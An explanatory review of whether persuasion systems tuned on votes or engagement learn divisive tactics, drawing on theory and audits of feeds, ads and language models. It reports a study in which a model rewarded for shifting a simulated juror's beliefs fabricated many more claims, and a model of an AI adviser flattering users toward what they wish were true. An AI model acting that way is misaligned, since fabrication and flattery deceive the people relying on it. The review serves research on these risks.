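# Whether AI persuasion systems trained on votes or engagement learn divisive tactics

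## What it means to train persuasion on votes or engagement

Persuasion optimization means adjusting a system that chooses or writes messages so that they draw more of some measured response from an audience. This response, called the success signal, can be a click, a reply, a vote, a donation or a belief shift, which is the difference in how strongly a listener holds a view before and after a message or conversation. Social media companies tune their feeds on engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Political campaigns tune their advertising on votes and donations, and companies and researchers now tune language models, the programs behind chatbots, on clicks and belief shifts. Critics of these systems fear that hostile messages score well, and that tuning on the score will therefore produce more of them.

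Engagement differs from persuasion. A reader may reply to a post to reject it, and a voter may change sides after a conversation without clicking anything. Evidence that a tactic gets replies is therefore weak evidence that it wins votes.

### Feeds, advertisements and language models

Feeds, advertising systems and language models all produce or choose messages, record how people respond, and favour the messages that scored well. For example, an imaginary candidate for a state legislature wants to keep a rural hospital open and has two drafts of a message. Draft A reads "Our hospital saves lives. I'll vote to keep it open." Draft B reads "The other party doesn't care if you die. Stop them before they close our hospital."

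A feed writes nothing; it ranks posts that other people wrote. X (2026), the platform formerly called Twitter, describes in its published code a model that takes in a user's past likes, replies and shares. For each candidate post, the model predicts the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, block its author and so on. The post's score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

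Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. X's description doesn't give the size of the weights, but in 2023 the company published those for an earlier version of the system. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports one data scientist's reading that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. Suppose the candidate posts both drafts, and the model gives draft A a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a retweet and 0.5% of a reply. Its score is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135, or about 0.2. Draft B, with a 6% chance of a like, 2% of a retweet and 2% of a reply, scores 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.54, or about 0.6. Draft B ranks higher even though it is less likely to get a like, and an angry reply counts as much as a grateful one. If the model also predicted enough blocks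 and mutes for draft B, draft A would rank higher.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*, Arvind Narayanan called the 2023 system a standard engagement predictor like those most major platforms use. He pointed out that its rankings come from data on past user behaviour, which the code does not contain. Nobody at the company specifies which posts should rank highest. The 2023 formula apparently left out how long people linger on a post, which Narayanan welcomed because people linger over trashy content that they would never choose to share, but X's 2026 list of predicted actions includes lingering.

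An advertising system works on messages supplied by a campaign's staff, and its basic tool is the A/B test, which compares versions of a message on randomly chosen groups. The campaign shows draft A to one group of voters, draft B to another, and something unrelated to a control group, then asks everyone how they intend to vote. Suppose 49% of the control group back the candidate, compared with 52% of those shown draft A and 50% of those shown draft B. The campaign pays to run draft A, and staff write the next drafts in its style. The same campaign might also email both drafts to past donors and find that draft B raises more money. Microtargeting, which means using data about narrow groups or individuals to choose or write messages for them, lets the campaign use both drafts. Such testing is common in American races. Swayable, which sells these tests, says in *Six Insights for Building Winning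 Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests in 2025 for the great majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts.

A language model writes the message, so tuning can change which messages exist as well as which ones people see. The simplest method is rejection fine-tuning, which *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) applied to models writing campaign statements for simulated voters. The model reads a candidate's biography and writes two statements, the audience votes, and the developers discard the loser and train the model to imitate the winner. Training minimizes the average of −log π(m | a), where a is the biography, m is the winning statement, and π(m | a) is the probability that the model writes m after reading a. The model trains on the winner in the same way whether the vote is twelve to eight or twenty to zero, so the training objective does not reflect that eight voters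 preferred the other statement.

A reward model is a second model that predicts the success signal from the text, so developers can score thousands of drafts without showing them to anyone. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Meta built from old Facebook ads. The company collected pairs of ads that had the same image and targeting and differed only in wording, marked the wording with the higher click rate as preferred, and trained the reward model on those preferences.

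Developers can use a reward model just to filter replies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained one on 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o to predict how far each reply would move a person's opinion. At every turn of a new conversation, their system generated at least twelve possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With two open-source models, this increased the average change of opinion among British adults by 2.3 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues, a method similar to rejection fine-tuning, produced no detectable increase.

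Reinforcement learning changes the writing model itself, over many rounds. The model writes, receives a score, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely the next time. Meta's ad-writing model, AdLlama, learned to maximize

predicted click appeal − β × (drift from the starting model) − α × (length)

where β and α set how heavily each penalty counts. In a ten-week test in 2024 with about 35,000 American advertisers, those who had AdLlama got click rates 6.7% higher than those whose model only imitated curated ads. That result concerns clicks on advertising in general, not political messages in particular.

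A conversational model can be rewarded for how much it shifts a listener's belief. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) rewarded a persuader for the gain in a simulated listener's final stance, and kept the listener fixed so that only the persuader learned. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a model played the prosecutor in historical London trials and argued before a simulated juror for three turns. The reward was the juror's final belief in conviction minus the starting belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Under the same rule, a model that moved a voter from a 30% to a 45% chance of backing the hospital candidate would earn 0.15, whether it did so by citing a budget figure or by stirring up contempt for the other party.

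### What counts as a divisive tactic

A divisive tactic is a feature of a message that sets one social or political group against another, such as hostility to opponents or "us versus them" framing. It usually targets an out-group, which is a group the reader does not belong to. In politics, the out-group is mostly the opposing party and its supporters. Draft B is divisive because it presents a whole party as indifferent to the reader's death.

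Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, distinguish antagonization from criticism. Antagonization portrays a person or group as an enemy, threat or hostile "other", or demeans them with insults, ridicule or dehumanizing metaphors. Criticism objects to actions, decisions or ideas but still treats the opponent as a legitimate participant in politics. Antagonization is slightly broader than "divisive tactic" because it includes insults to a single politician that don't involve any group. It is hard to tell apart from criticism, even with a written codebook. The two researchers labelled 1,000 German tweets separately and at first disagreed on 256 of them.

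Sharp disagreement alone is not divisive. "Closing this hospital would be a disgrace, and I will fight every member who votes for it" is fierce and refers to opponents, but it attacks a vote they could still change. "Anyone who votes for it is an enemy of this county" is divisive. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) likewise treats civil disagreement with another group as acceptable and even desirable, and its coders recorded both mentions of a group and their apparent purpose.

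Criticism can be accurate and very damaging without being divisive. "The other party cut the hospital's budget three times, and then the emergency room closed" may well make readers angrier at that party, but if true, it is a claim about the party's record, which the party can answer. Adding "because they despise people like you" would make it divisive.

An identity appeal asks people to agree because of the group they belong to, and it need not attack another group. "Farm families look after their own, so keep the hospital open" is a borderline case because "their own" hints at outsiders, but it gives the reader nobody to resent. In social psychology, *Intergroup Bias in Attitudes Toward Restrictions on Uncivil Political Expression* (2023) similarly describes favouritism toward one's own group and derogation of other groups as conceptually distinct. Huber, Meyer and Wagner, in *Social group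 appeals in party rhetoric*, separate appeals for a group from appeals against it. They expected the effect of each to depend on the listener, so praise for farmers should reduce support among people who dislike farmers.

Populist rhetoric sets a virtuous "people" against a corrupt or dangerous group, as in "The insiders sold your hospital. Take it back." Most of it is divisive by definition, but El and Zou also count phrases such as "fight for the people" as populist, which a candidate can use without blaming anyone.

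Whether a message is false is separate from whether it is divisive. "The hospital made a profit last year" is false if the hospital made a loss, but it attacks nobody. "Most of the members who voted to close it live in the city" might be true, and whether it is divisive depends on whether the candidate goes on to discuss the vote or to blame city people. Divisive messages can be either persuasion or manipulation, as Simon (2026) defines them in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation deceives them.

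Emotional language is also a poor guide to whether a message is divisive. "My father died in an ambulance forty miles from the nearest bed, and I am still furious" is emotional but sets no group against another. The joke "City people would need a map to find a sick farmer" is divisive. Pournaki and Olbrich raise this problem with sentiment analysis, software that rates text as positive or negative, because people often express hostility through irony, sarcasm or ridicule, in words that carry no negative emotion.

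### Divided audiences and the question to be answered

The effect of a message on its audience needs its own measures. Affective polarization is dislike of the opposing party's supporters, while issue polarization is the distance between groups' positions on policy. Two parties' voters might nearly agree on hospital funding and still detest each other, or disagree widely and get along. Surveys usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate their warmth toward a group from 0 to 100. *Falling Through the Cracks* (2019), for example, uses thermometer ratings of Democrats, Republicans and independents from the American National Election Studies, a long-running national survey.

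Results also depend on how researchers define a group. *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians* (2025) compares politicians' negative tweets about the other side with their positive tweets about their own. Negative tweets were more common when "own side" meant the politician's party, but the two kinds were almost equally common when it meant the wider bloc of allied parties.

A message can be divisive without dividing its audience, and vice versa. A plan to pay for the hospital by closing the county library could split voters evenly without using a hostile word. Draft B could please nearly everyone who reads it if the campaign sends it only to supporters. Pournaki and Olbrich cite psychological research in which a shared dislike brings people closer together, and they argue that a common antagonist is most useful to a group whose members have little else in common. They regard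 antagonizing rhetoric as one potential driver of affective polarization, but that doesn't establish how much any particular message adds.

The first question is whether tuning a system for votes or engagement increases the share of its messages that are divisive. For a language model, the comparison is between its outputs before and after tuning, on the same prompts. For a campaign, it is between all the drafts and the ones it pays to run. For a feed, it is between what users see and what they would see if the same posts arrived in a neutral order, such as newest first. Suppose 20 of a campaign's 100 drafts are divisive and testing keeps the best ten. If two of those ten are divisive, the share is still 20%, but if four are, testing has doubled it. A single hostile advertisement from a tuned system proves little, because the untuned system would have produced some too. Tuning raises the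 share when divisive messages tend to outscore the others (a positive covariance between divisiveness and score) and lowers it when the audience punishes hostility.

Training on votes or engagement can increase hostility without anyone intending it. X's scoring formula, for example, has no term for hostility. Meta's engineers did not want long advertisements, but their model tended to write them, so Jiang and colleagues had to add the length penalty, and contempt is far harder to notice than length. Wei and colleagues found a more serious side effect. When they rewarded a model only for shifting the beliefs of a juror who was hard to convince, its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest tactics such as logical appeals were also associated with larger belief shifts, but the reward did not distinguish them from dishonest ones, so training could settle on whichever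 high-scoring behaviour was easiest to find. This finding concerns fabrication rather than hostility between groups, and the juror was a language model. Whether tuning also increases division depends on how a given audience responds to divisive messages.

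## Theory of when a success signal rewards division

Tuning makes high-scoring messages more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which it also makes some other feature of the messages more common. The paper examines how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's preferences between its answers, increases sycophancy, the model's tendency to endorse a user's mistaken beliefs. The same mathematics holds for any feature that can be scored, including hostility to an out-group.

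### The covariance condition

Suppose a model writes message m with probability π₀(m) before tuning, and the message earns a reward r(m), such as the votes it brings in. Developers usually aim for a high average reward while penalizing drift from the model's starting behaviour. The best possible trade-off between the two gives each message the new probability

π_β(m) = π₀(m) × exp(β r(m)) / Z(β)

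Here β is the strength of tuning, exp is the exponential function, and Z(β) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0 the model behaves as it did before. At β = 1, each extra point of reward makes a message about 2.7 times as likely relative to a message without it. (The β in AdLlama's formula weighed the drift penalty, so a larger value there meant weaker tuning.)

Let z(m) be any trait of the message, for example 1 if it is divisive and 0 if it is not. The average of z is then the share of messages that are divisive. As β grows, this average changes at the rate

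d/dβ E_β[z] = Cov_β(z, r) = E_β[z × r] − E_β[z] × E_β[r]

where E_β means the average over the messages the model writes at tuning strength β. The covariance, Cov, is positive when messages with more of the trait tend to earn above-average rewards. The proof takes a few lines. The average of z equals N/Z, where N is the sum of π₀(m) z(m) exp(β r(m)) over all messages and Z is the same sum without z(m). Differentiating either sum by β multiplies each of its terms by r(m), and the quotient rule then gives the covariance.

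For a yes-or-no trait the formula becomes simpler. If a share p of the messages is divisive,

Cov(z, r) = p(1 − p) × (average reward of divisive messages − average reward of the others)

Suppose 20 of a campaign's 100 drafts are divisive and score half a point more on average. The divisive share initially rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points per unit of β. If every divisive draft has exactly this advantage over every other draft, the share reaches 29% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 4. If the divisive drafts score half a point less, the share falls. Because the rate is proportional to p(1 − p), reweighting has no effect on a model that never writes divisive messages (p = 0), whatever the reward.

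The definition of r matters only where it changes how messages compare with each other. Cheng and You's reward subtracts what the listener's initial beliefs would have yielded. This subtracts the same amount from the reward for every message to that listener, so the covariance doesn't change. Changing the audience, however, can change the covariance. When a campaign tunes separately for several audiences, the covariance within each audience matters, so its emails to supporters can become more hostile while its letters to undecided voters become milder.

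Feeds and advertising campaigns follow a similar rule, although they choose among messages that people wrote. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, applies an equation from evolutionary biology to learning algorithms:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

For a feed, w is a message's new share of views divided by its old share, and Δz is any change in the message itself. The covariance measures the effect of selection, and the other term measures the effect of editing. If campaign staff add an insult to each winning draft before the next test, average hostility rises even if hostile drafts did no better than the rest. Selection among messages therefore increases divisiveness only if divisiveness covaries with reward, but editing can add hostility without that covariance.

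A trait can also become more common because it accompanies another trait that succeeds. Suppose half of 100 drafts name the hospital that would close, half are vague, and voters respond only to whether a draft names the hospital. Fifteen of the specific drafts are hostile, but only five of the vague ones are. A campaign that keeps the specific drafts raises the hostile share from 20% to 30%, although hostility won no votes. Frank's version for several traits separates this indirect effect from a trait's direct effect. The change in hostility equals its variance times its direct effect on success, plus its covariance with specificity times specificity's direct effect. Here the direct effect of hostility is zero, so the campaign could ban hostile drafts without losing votes. The same could happen if hostile messages had a higher information density, meaning more factual claims per message,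 and the facts did the persuading. A measured correlation between a strategy and belief shift is therefore enough to predict whether tuning will make the strategy more or less common, but it does not show that the strategy itself persuades anyone.

The covariance can change sign as tuning gets stronger, because strong tuning depends on rare, very successful messages. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case, which can be applied to campaign drafts. Suppose every divisive draft scores 1, while 99% of the constructive drafts score 0 and 1% score 10. The divisive drafts have the higher average, 1 against 0.1, so weak tuning (β = 0.2) raises their share from 20% to 22%. At β = 0.5, the few high-scoring constructive drafts become so much more probable that the divisive share falls to 14%. The reverse can happen if a few attacks are extraordinarily successful. A test of a lightly tuned model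 may therefore wrongly predict how a heavily tuned one behaves.

Rejection fine-tuning ignores the size of a win, so it makes divisive drafts more common if they beat other drafts more than half the time. In a pool where 20% of drafts are divisive, 4% of random pairs contain two divisive drafts and 32% contain exactly one. If the divisive draft wins 60% of these mixed pairs, the winners are 4% + 19.2% = 23.2% divisive. If attacks beat policy messages by a single vote nine times in ten but lose by twenty votes the tenth time, rejection fine-tuning would make attacks more common. Light tuning on the number of votes would make them rarer, because they do 1.1 votes worse on average. When a system picks the best of a dozen candidates, as Hackenburg and colleagues' did, the result depends mostly on which kind of message fills the very top of the ranking.

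Shapira and colleagues tested the condition on sycophancy. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The derivation assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, but these results are evidence that the sign of the reward gap still predicts the direction of change in real models. They don't show whether the gap is positive or negative for hostility.

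### An election with 100 voters

Whether votes reward division can depend on small differences in turnout, as an invented election shows. The candidate from the hospital example has 40 supporters and 40 opponents, and half of the 20 undecided voters turn out. After a policy message, 60% of each side turns out, and the candidate wins 55% of the undecided votes. After an attack on the other party, 66% of supporters and 62% of opponents turn out, and the candidate wins 48% of the undecided votes. The attack draws 30 replies online, and the policy message draws 10. The last row of the table gives the result if the attack brings out 64% of opponents instead. Fractions of a vote are averages over many such elections.

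| Message | Votes for the candidate | Votes against | Lead | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy message | 24 + 5.5 = 29.5 | 24 + 4.5 = 28.5 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Attack, 62% of opponents vote | 26.4 + 4.8 = 31.2 | 24.8 + 5.2 = 30.0 | 1.2 | 30 |
| Attack, 64% of opponents vote | 26.4 + 4.8 = 31.2 | 25.6 + 5.2 = 30.8 | 0.4 | 30 |

The attack persuades fewer undecided voters than the policy message does, so its gains come entirely from turnout. It brings out 2.4 more supporters but also 0.8 more opponents, and the change among undecided voters reduces the candidate's lead by 1.4 votes, which leaves a net gain of 0.2 votes. If 64% of opponents vote, the attack brings out 1.6 more of them and leaves the candidate 0.6 votes worse off than the policy message does. The two messages tie when 62.5% of opponents vote.

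A system tuned on the lead would therefore learn to attack in one case and to discuss policy in the other. One tuned on replies would choose the attack in both cases, and one tuned on persuading the undecided would choose the policy message in both. "Votes" is also an ambiguous success signal, because a system that counts only the candidate's own votes would favor the attack, 31.2 to 29.5, however many opponents it provokes. Ease of measurement adds a further bias toward engagement, since a campaign would need a very large experiment to distinguish a lead of 1.2 from a lead of 1.0 but could easily tell 30 replies from 10.

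### Moderation and extremism in the pursuit of votes

Economists traditionally expected the pursuit of votes to produce moderation. The median-voter theory, as summarised in The New York Times' *Why are Americans so divided over religious issues?* (2004), predicts that candidates in a majoritarian system will converge toward the centre to attract as many votes as possible. In a simple example, voters lie on a line from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, with the median voter at 0, and each votes for the nearer of two candidates. A candidate at 0.4 who faces a rival at 0 wins only the voters to the right of 0.2, who are fewer than half. That candidate can win more voters by moving toward 0, and once both candidates are there, neither can gain by leaving.

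The argument assumes a single issue, full turnout and voters who all know where the candidates stand. If all 100 voters in the invented election had to vote, and the undecided split as before, the policy message would win 51 to 49 and the attack would lose 49.6 to 50.4. But the argument is about policy positions, and a candidate can hold a centrist position on hospitals while treating the other party with contempt. Competing for voters in the middle discourages hostility only if those voters dislike it, as they do in this example.

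In *Strategic Extremism*, Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shapiro (2005) ask why American party platforms diverged on religious issues such as abortion. They identify two necessary conditions for an extreme platform to win votes. First, the party must have something to gain from its own supporters, who might otherwise stay home or not donate. Second, the extreme position must energize those supporters more than it energizes opponents.

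Abstention alone does not satisfy the second condition in their model, because an extreme platform also gives opponents a stronger reason to vote. The difference comes from who hears about it. Glaeser and colleagues assume that a party's supporters are more likely than others to learn of a change in its platform, through churches, unions, direct mail or speeches to the faithful. In the version where every citizen sides with one of the parties, the right-wing party's position is

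position = (a − n) / (a + n) × (average distance of voters from the centre)

where a is the probability that a supporter learns of the platform and n is the probability that an opponent does. Each person who hears the platform pulls it toward his or her own preferred policy, so the party settles at the average preference of its listeners. Suppose voters are spread evenly along the line, so that their average distance from the centre is 0.5. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to hear, the party stays at 0. If 60% of supporters and 40% of opponents hear, it moves to 0.1, and if the figures are 90% and 10%, it moves to 0.4.

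Opponents may guess correctly that the party has become extreme, but they would not hear about a return to the centre, so moving back would disappoint its supporters and gain nothing. The left-wing party faces the same incentive. Both end up with an even chance of winning, just as if they had stayed in the centre, but the median voter is worse off. Each party would prefer to give up its private channel to supporters, since voters would then expect it to stay moderate. Tuning on votes could thus make both campaigns more extreme without helping either to win.

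Several changes weaken the result. If news media quickly broadcast every speech to everyone, n approaches a and the parties move back toward the centre. A party also gains less by stirring up its own side when more people always vote. Extremism disappears if the people who hear the message have the same average preferences as everyone else. Microtargeting has the opposite effect because it lets a campaign speak to supporters without opponents noticing. In the 100-voter election, this would keep turnout among opponents at 62% instead of 64%.

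Glaeser and colleagues tested their model's prediction that religion should divide politics most where about half the population regularly attends services. A small religious group offers few votes, while a very large one resembles the whole electorate and so has moderate preferences on average. In surveys from many countries in the 1980s and 1990s, the link between religious belief and right-wing identification was strongest where about 45% of people attended at least monthly. It was weak in Norway, where attendance is low, and in the Philippines, where it is high. The pattern fits the model, but it comes from comparisons between countries, and the data cover who supports the right but not what campaigns said to different groups.

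Glaeser and colleagues also looked for signs that the extremism was strategic. If politicians take extreme positions to win votes, their messages should be more extreme than their policies, whereas politicians who hold extreme views themselves should govern more extremely than they campaign. From 1970 to 2000, the number of abortions per thousand live births was 313 under Democratic presidents and 294 under Republicans, a statistically insignificant difference, even though the parties' platforms on abortion moved apart. On taxes, the platforms were similar but the policies differed. They call these comparisons preliminary because many things besides the president affect both outcomes.

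An extreme policy need not be divisive, so the model applies to hostility only if hostility affects turnout as an extreme position does, by attracting supporters who hear it more than it provokes opponents. That is plausible for draft B in a private email, but less so for the same words in a televised debate.

### Engagement and what users want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a feed tuned for engagement can promote content that its users would rather not see, even if the company only wants to make them happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

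Their model divides each user into an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2", and it treats system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. After each post, system 1 moves on to the next one automatically with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. If system 1 does not act, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 remains interested after each post with probability q. While interested, it gets an average value v from a post, and it always gives up a value W that the user could have had by doing something else. For anyone who uses the platform, the expected number of posts viewed, T, and the expected net benefit, S, are

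T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the time when system 2 is interested. The second covers the posts that the user then views on impulse, each of which has no value to the user and reduces the net benefit by W. With v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and no impulsive viewing (p = 0), the user views five posts and gets a net benefit of 5. If the platform raises p to 0.8, the user views nine posts but the benefit falls to 1. If it instead keeps p at 0 and makes the content interesting for longer (q = 8/9), the user also views nine posts, but the benefit rises to 9. Both changes produce the same session length, so the platform cannot tell from session length whether it has helped or harmed its users.

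If the platform keeps raising p, viewing time grows until the benefit reaches zero, here at ten posts. If p rises further, system 2 decides not to visit, and engagement drops from ten posts to none. In the model, the users who engage most can therefore be the ones closest to quitting.

Engagement is a better guide to user benefit under other assumptions. If users never view impulsively, improvements that hold their interest for longer raise both T and S. Content that appeals to impulse can also be worth more to system 2, as a funny explanation of a budget might be. Engagement and benefit then rise together up to a point. The results also depend on the simplifying assumptions that posts are independent, that the user knows how good they are on average, and that past viewing does not change future tastes. Treating system 2 as the real person is also a choice, since some people enjoy an argument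 and don't regret it.

The model includes nothing about politics. It would explain a hostile feed if hostile posts raise p more than they raise v or q, and only evidence about users can establish whether they do. Some of that evidence comes from comparing people's behaviour with their stated preferences, meaning what they say they want to see. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), 20 young American adults often engaged with posts from unreliable news sources although they said they wanted high-quality information. When they arranged a feed for an imaginary user according to that person's values, they chose better sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. The study excluded four people who showed no gap between stated preference and behaviour, so it cannot show how common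 the gap is. It also measured the reliability of sources rather than the hostility of posts, and a reliable newspaper can publish a hostile column.

### Advice that tells users what they would like to believe

Users can also become polarized without any hostile message. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI adviser that knows more than the user about a relevant fact. The adviser's objective combines accuracy with how well off the user feels after hearing the answer, which gives it an incentive to tilt its advice toward what the user would like to be true.

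Sophisticated users expect the tilt and discount it, but they still learn less because the answers depend less on the facts. Naive users mistake the flattery for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs. This can make these users more extreme and push those with different preferences further apart.

The distortion is worst for people whose preferences and beliefs conflict. Imagine a voter who wants lower taxes but suspects that a tax cut would close the hospital. An adviser that gives weight to this voter's feelings has an incentive to play down the risk. A voter who wants the tax cut and already believes the hospital is safe needs less reassurance, so the adviser has less incentive to distort the facts. *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) therefore concludes that the main danger is to people who are torn and uncertain,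 who may also be the most likely to ask an AI, rather than to people in an echo chamber.

This bears only indirectly on the effects of tuning. Perceived welfare resembles the user ratings on which companies train chatbots, but it is neither a vote nor a click, and the polarization in the model concerns beliefs rather than attacks on an out-group. A chatbot could reassure the torn voter about the hospital without criticizing the other party. A reward for pleasing users would favour hostility only if hostile answers pleased them more. Egorov and Sonin offer a way to measure the tilt in a real system. Researchers can vary a user's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently and infer from the changes in advice how strongly the answers depend on the facts, without changing the facts themselves.

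## Audits of what engagement-ranked feeds promote

Researchers study real feeds in two main ways. Some collect many posts and look for traits that go with more likes, shares or replies, which amounts to estimating the covariance between a trait and the success signal. Others audit a live ranking system by recording what it shows users and comparing that with what the same users would see if the posts were ranked differently. An audit directly measures the change in the share of divisive posts, and outsiders can run one without the company's help.

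### Which posts people share

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, studied 563,312 tweets about three polarizing moral and political issues. They counted moral-emotional words, which express both a moral judgement and a feeling, and found that each additional one was associated with about 20% more sharing. The increase was larger within liberal and conservative networks than between them. However, moral-emotional language is a broader category than divisive tactics, because it need not attack any group.

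Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, came closer to measuring division. They collected 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, most of them from 2016 to 2020. In each post they counted the words that referred to either political side, such as politicians' names and labels like "leftist" or "right-wing". They controlled for emotional wording, follower count and whether the post had a link or a picture. Each word about the opposing side was associated with about 67% more shares, while words about the author's own side had no statistically significant association with sharing. Each moral-emotional word was associated with about 10% more shares, half the 2017 figure. The out-group effect was larger for members of Congress (99% per word) than for news outlets (41%), and it did not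 differ detectably between the two political sides.

These figures cover all mentions of the other side, hostile or not. One of the most widely shared posts from liberal news outlets simply announced that Donald Trump had been impeached, and it counted as an out-group post because it named him. The effect does not depend on famous names, since when only labels such as "leftist" were counted, each one was associated with 91% more shares. Rathje and colleagues also examined Facebook reactions. Each word about the opposing side was associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions, and each word about the author's own side with 57% more "love" reactions. Hostile posts would produce this pattern, but so would accurate reports of things the other side did that readers hated.

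The advantage of hostility also varies with the news. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined posts by partisan accounts around two events in July 2024, the attempted assassination of Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race. Hostility to the out-group was normally the strongest predictor of engagement for both parties. Immediately after a threat to a party's leadership, solidarity with one's own side became a significantly stronger predictor than before. The paper extends earlier work on Ukraine. *Social identity correlates of social media engagement before and after the 2022 Russian invasion of Ukraine* compared the six months before the invasion with the six months after. A feed tuned on engagement during a crisis could therefore promote more appeals to group identity without promoting more attacks.

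Share counts mix readers' reactions with the platform's choices. A post gathers more shares if the ranking system shows it to more people, or if its author's followers already enjoy attacks. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that the earlier studies did not control for whom users follow, and that replications of the moral-emotional result were mixed. Brady, Rathje and colleagues have since run a replication on 849,266 messages in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the correlation, but it can't show how much of the correlation the ranking system produced.

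### Two timelines for the same user

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter by comparing two timelines for the same person. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their personalized timeline. The extension covered the screen while it did this so that nobody read the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of the roughly twenty tweets, shuffled together. People could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of timelines.

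Participants judged whether each tweet concerned a political or social issue. If it did, they placed it on a scale from far left (−2) to far right (+2), and its distance from zero measured its partisanship. A left- or right-leaning tweet counted as hostile to the out-group if the participant saw anger, frustration or hostility in it toward a person or group on the other side. Participants also rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. GPT-4 also labelled the tweets from their text alone, and its labels led to broadly the same conclusions. This measure of hostility covers more than divisive tactics, because it includes frustration with a single politician and readers may see hostility in fair criticism.

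The engagement-ranked timeline contained more hostility on every measure. The table combines the averages for all tweets with the percentages for political tweets that Milli and colleagues reported in a 2023 version of the paper.

| Tweets | Newest first | Ranked by engagement |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: hostile to the author's out-group | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Political tweets: hostile to the author's out-group | 38% | 46% |
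| Political tweets: author seems angry | 52% | 62% |
| Political tweets: from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Political tweets: from the opposing side | 11% | 16% |

Ranking by engagement thus added about three hostile tweets per hundred, an increase of more than a third. (In a supplementary count, the hostile share of political tweets was slightly lower, at 37% and 44%.) Hostility and partisanship each rose by 0.24 standard deviations, with one standard deviation being the typical spread between participants' chronological timelines. Authors' anger rose by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and by 0.75 among political ones. Hostility and partisanship rose for both left-leaning and right-leaning users.

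The ranking increased tweets from the opposing side more than tweets from the reader's own side. Nearly all of this change was among left-leaning users, whose share of right-leaning political tweets rose from 8% to 16%. For right-leaning users, the share of left-leaning tweets was 21% in both timelines. Some of the added hostility was therefore probably aimed at the reader's own side.

After reading tweets from the engagement-ranked timeline, participants reported feeling worse about the opposing side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08) than after reading tweets from the chronological one. They answered about each tweet right after reading it, so the result does not establish a lasting rise in affective polarization. The 2023 version called the study a randomized experiment, but the study randomized only the order of the tweets in the survey and changed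 nobody's feed. The published version calls it an audit. Studies that change people's feeds, such as Brady's 2026 experiment on Bluesky, are better suited to measuring effects on attitudes.

Survey participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets in the engagement-ranked timeline lower, by 0.18. Twitter had found in its own experiments that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. So for political content, time spent and stated preferences diverged, as can happen in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive viewing. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by stated preference, hostility fell.

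Chronological order is an imperfect baseline because it favours accounts that post constantly. Reuters and The New York Times appeared most often in the chronological timelines, with more than 500 tweets each, and the engagement ranking reduced their presence more than any other account's. News agencies mostly write in a flat tone, so part of the rise in anger may come from showing fewer of their posts, which many rankings unrelated to engagement would also do. The typical tweet was also about 15 hours old in the engagement-ranked timeline, compared with an hour and a half in the chronological one. Comparing the engagement ranking with a random selection of the past day's tweets, limited to one per account, would help separate the effect of promoting angry tweets from the effect of showing fewer tweets from frequent posters.

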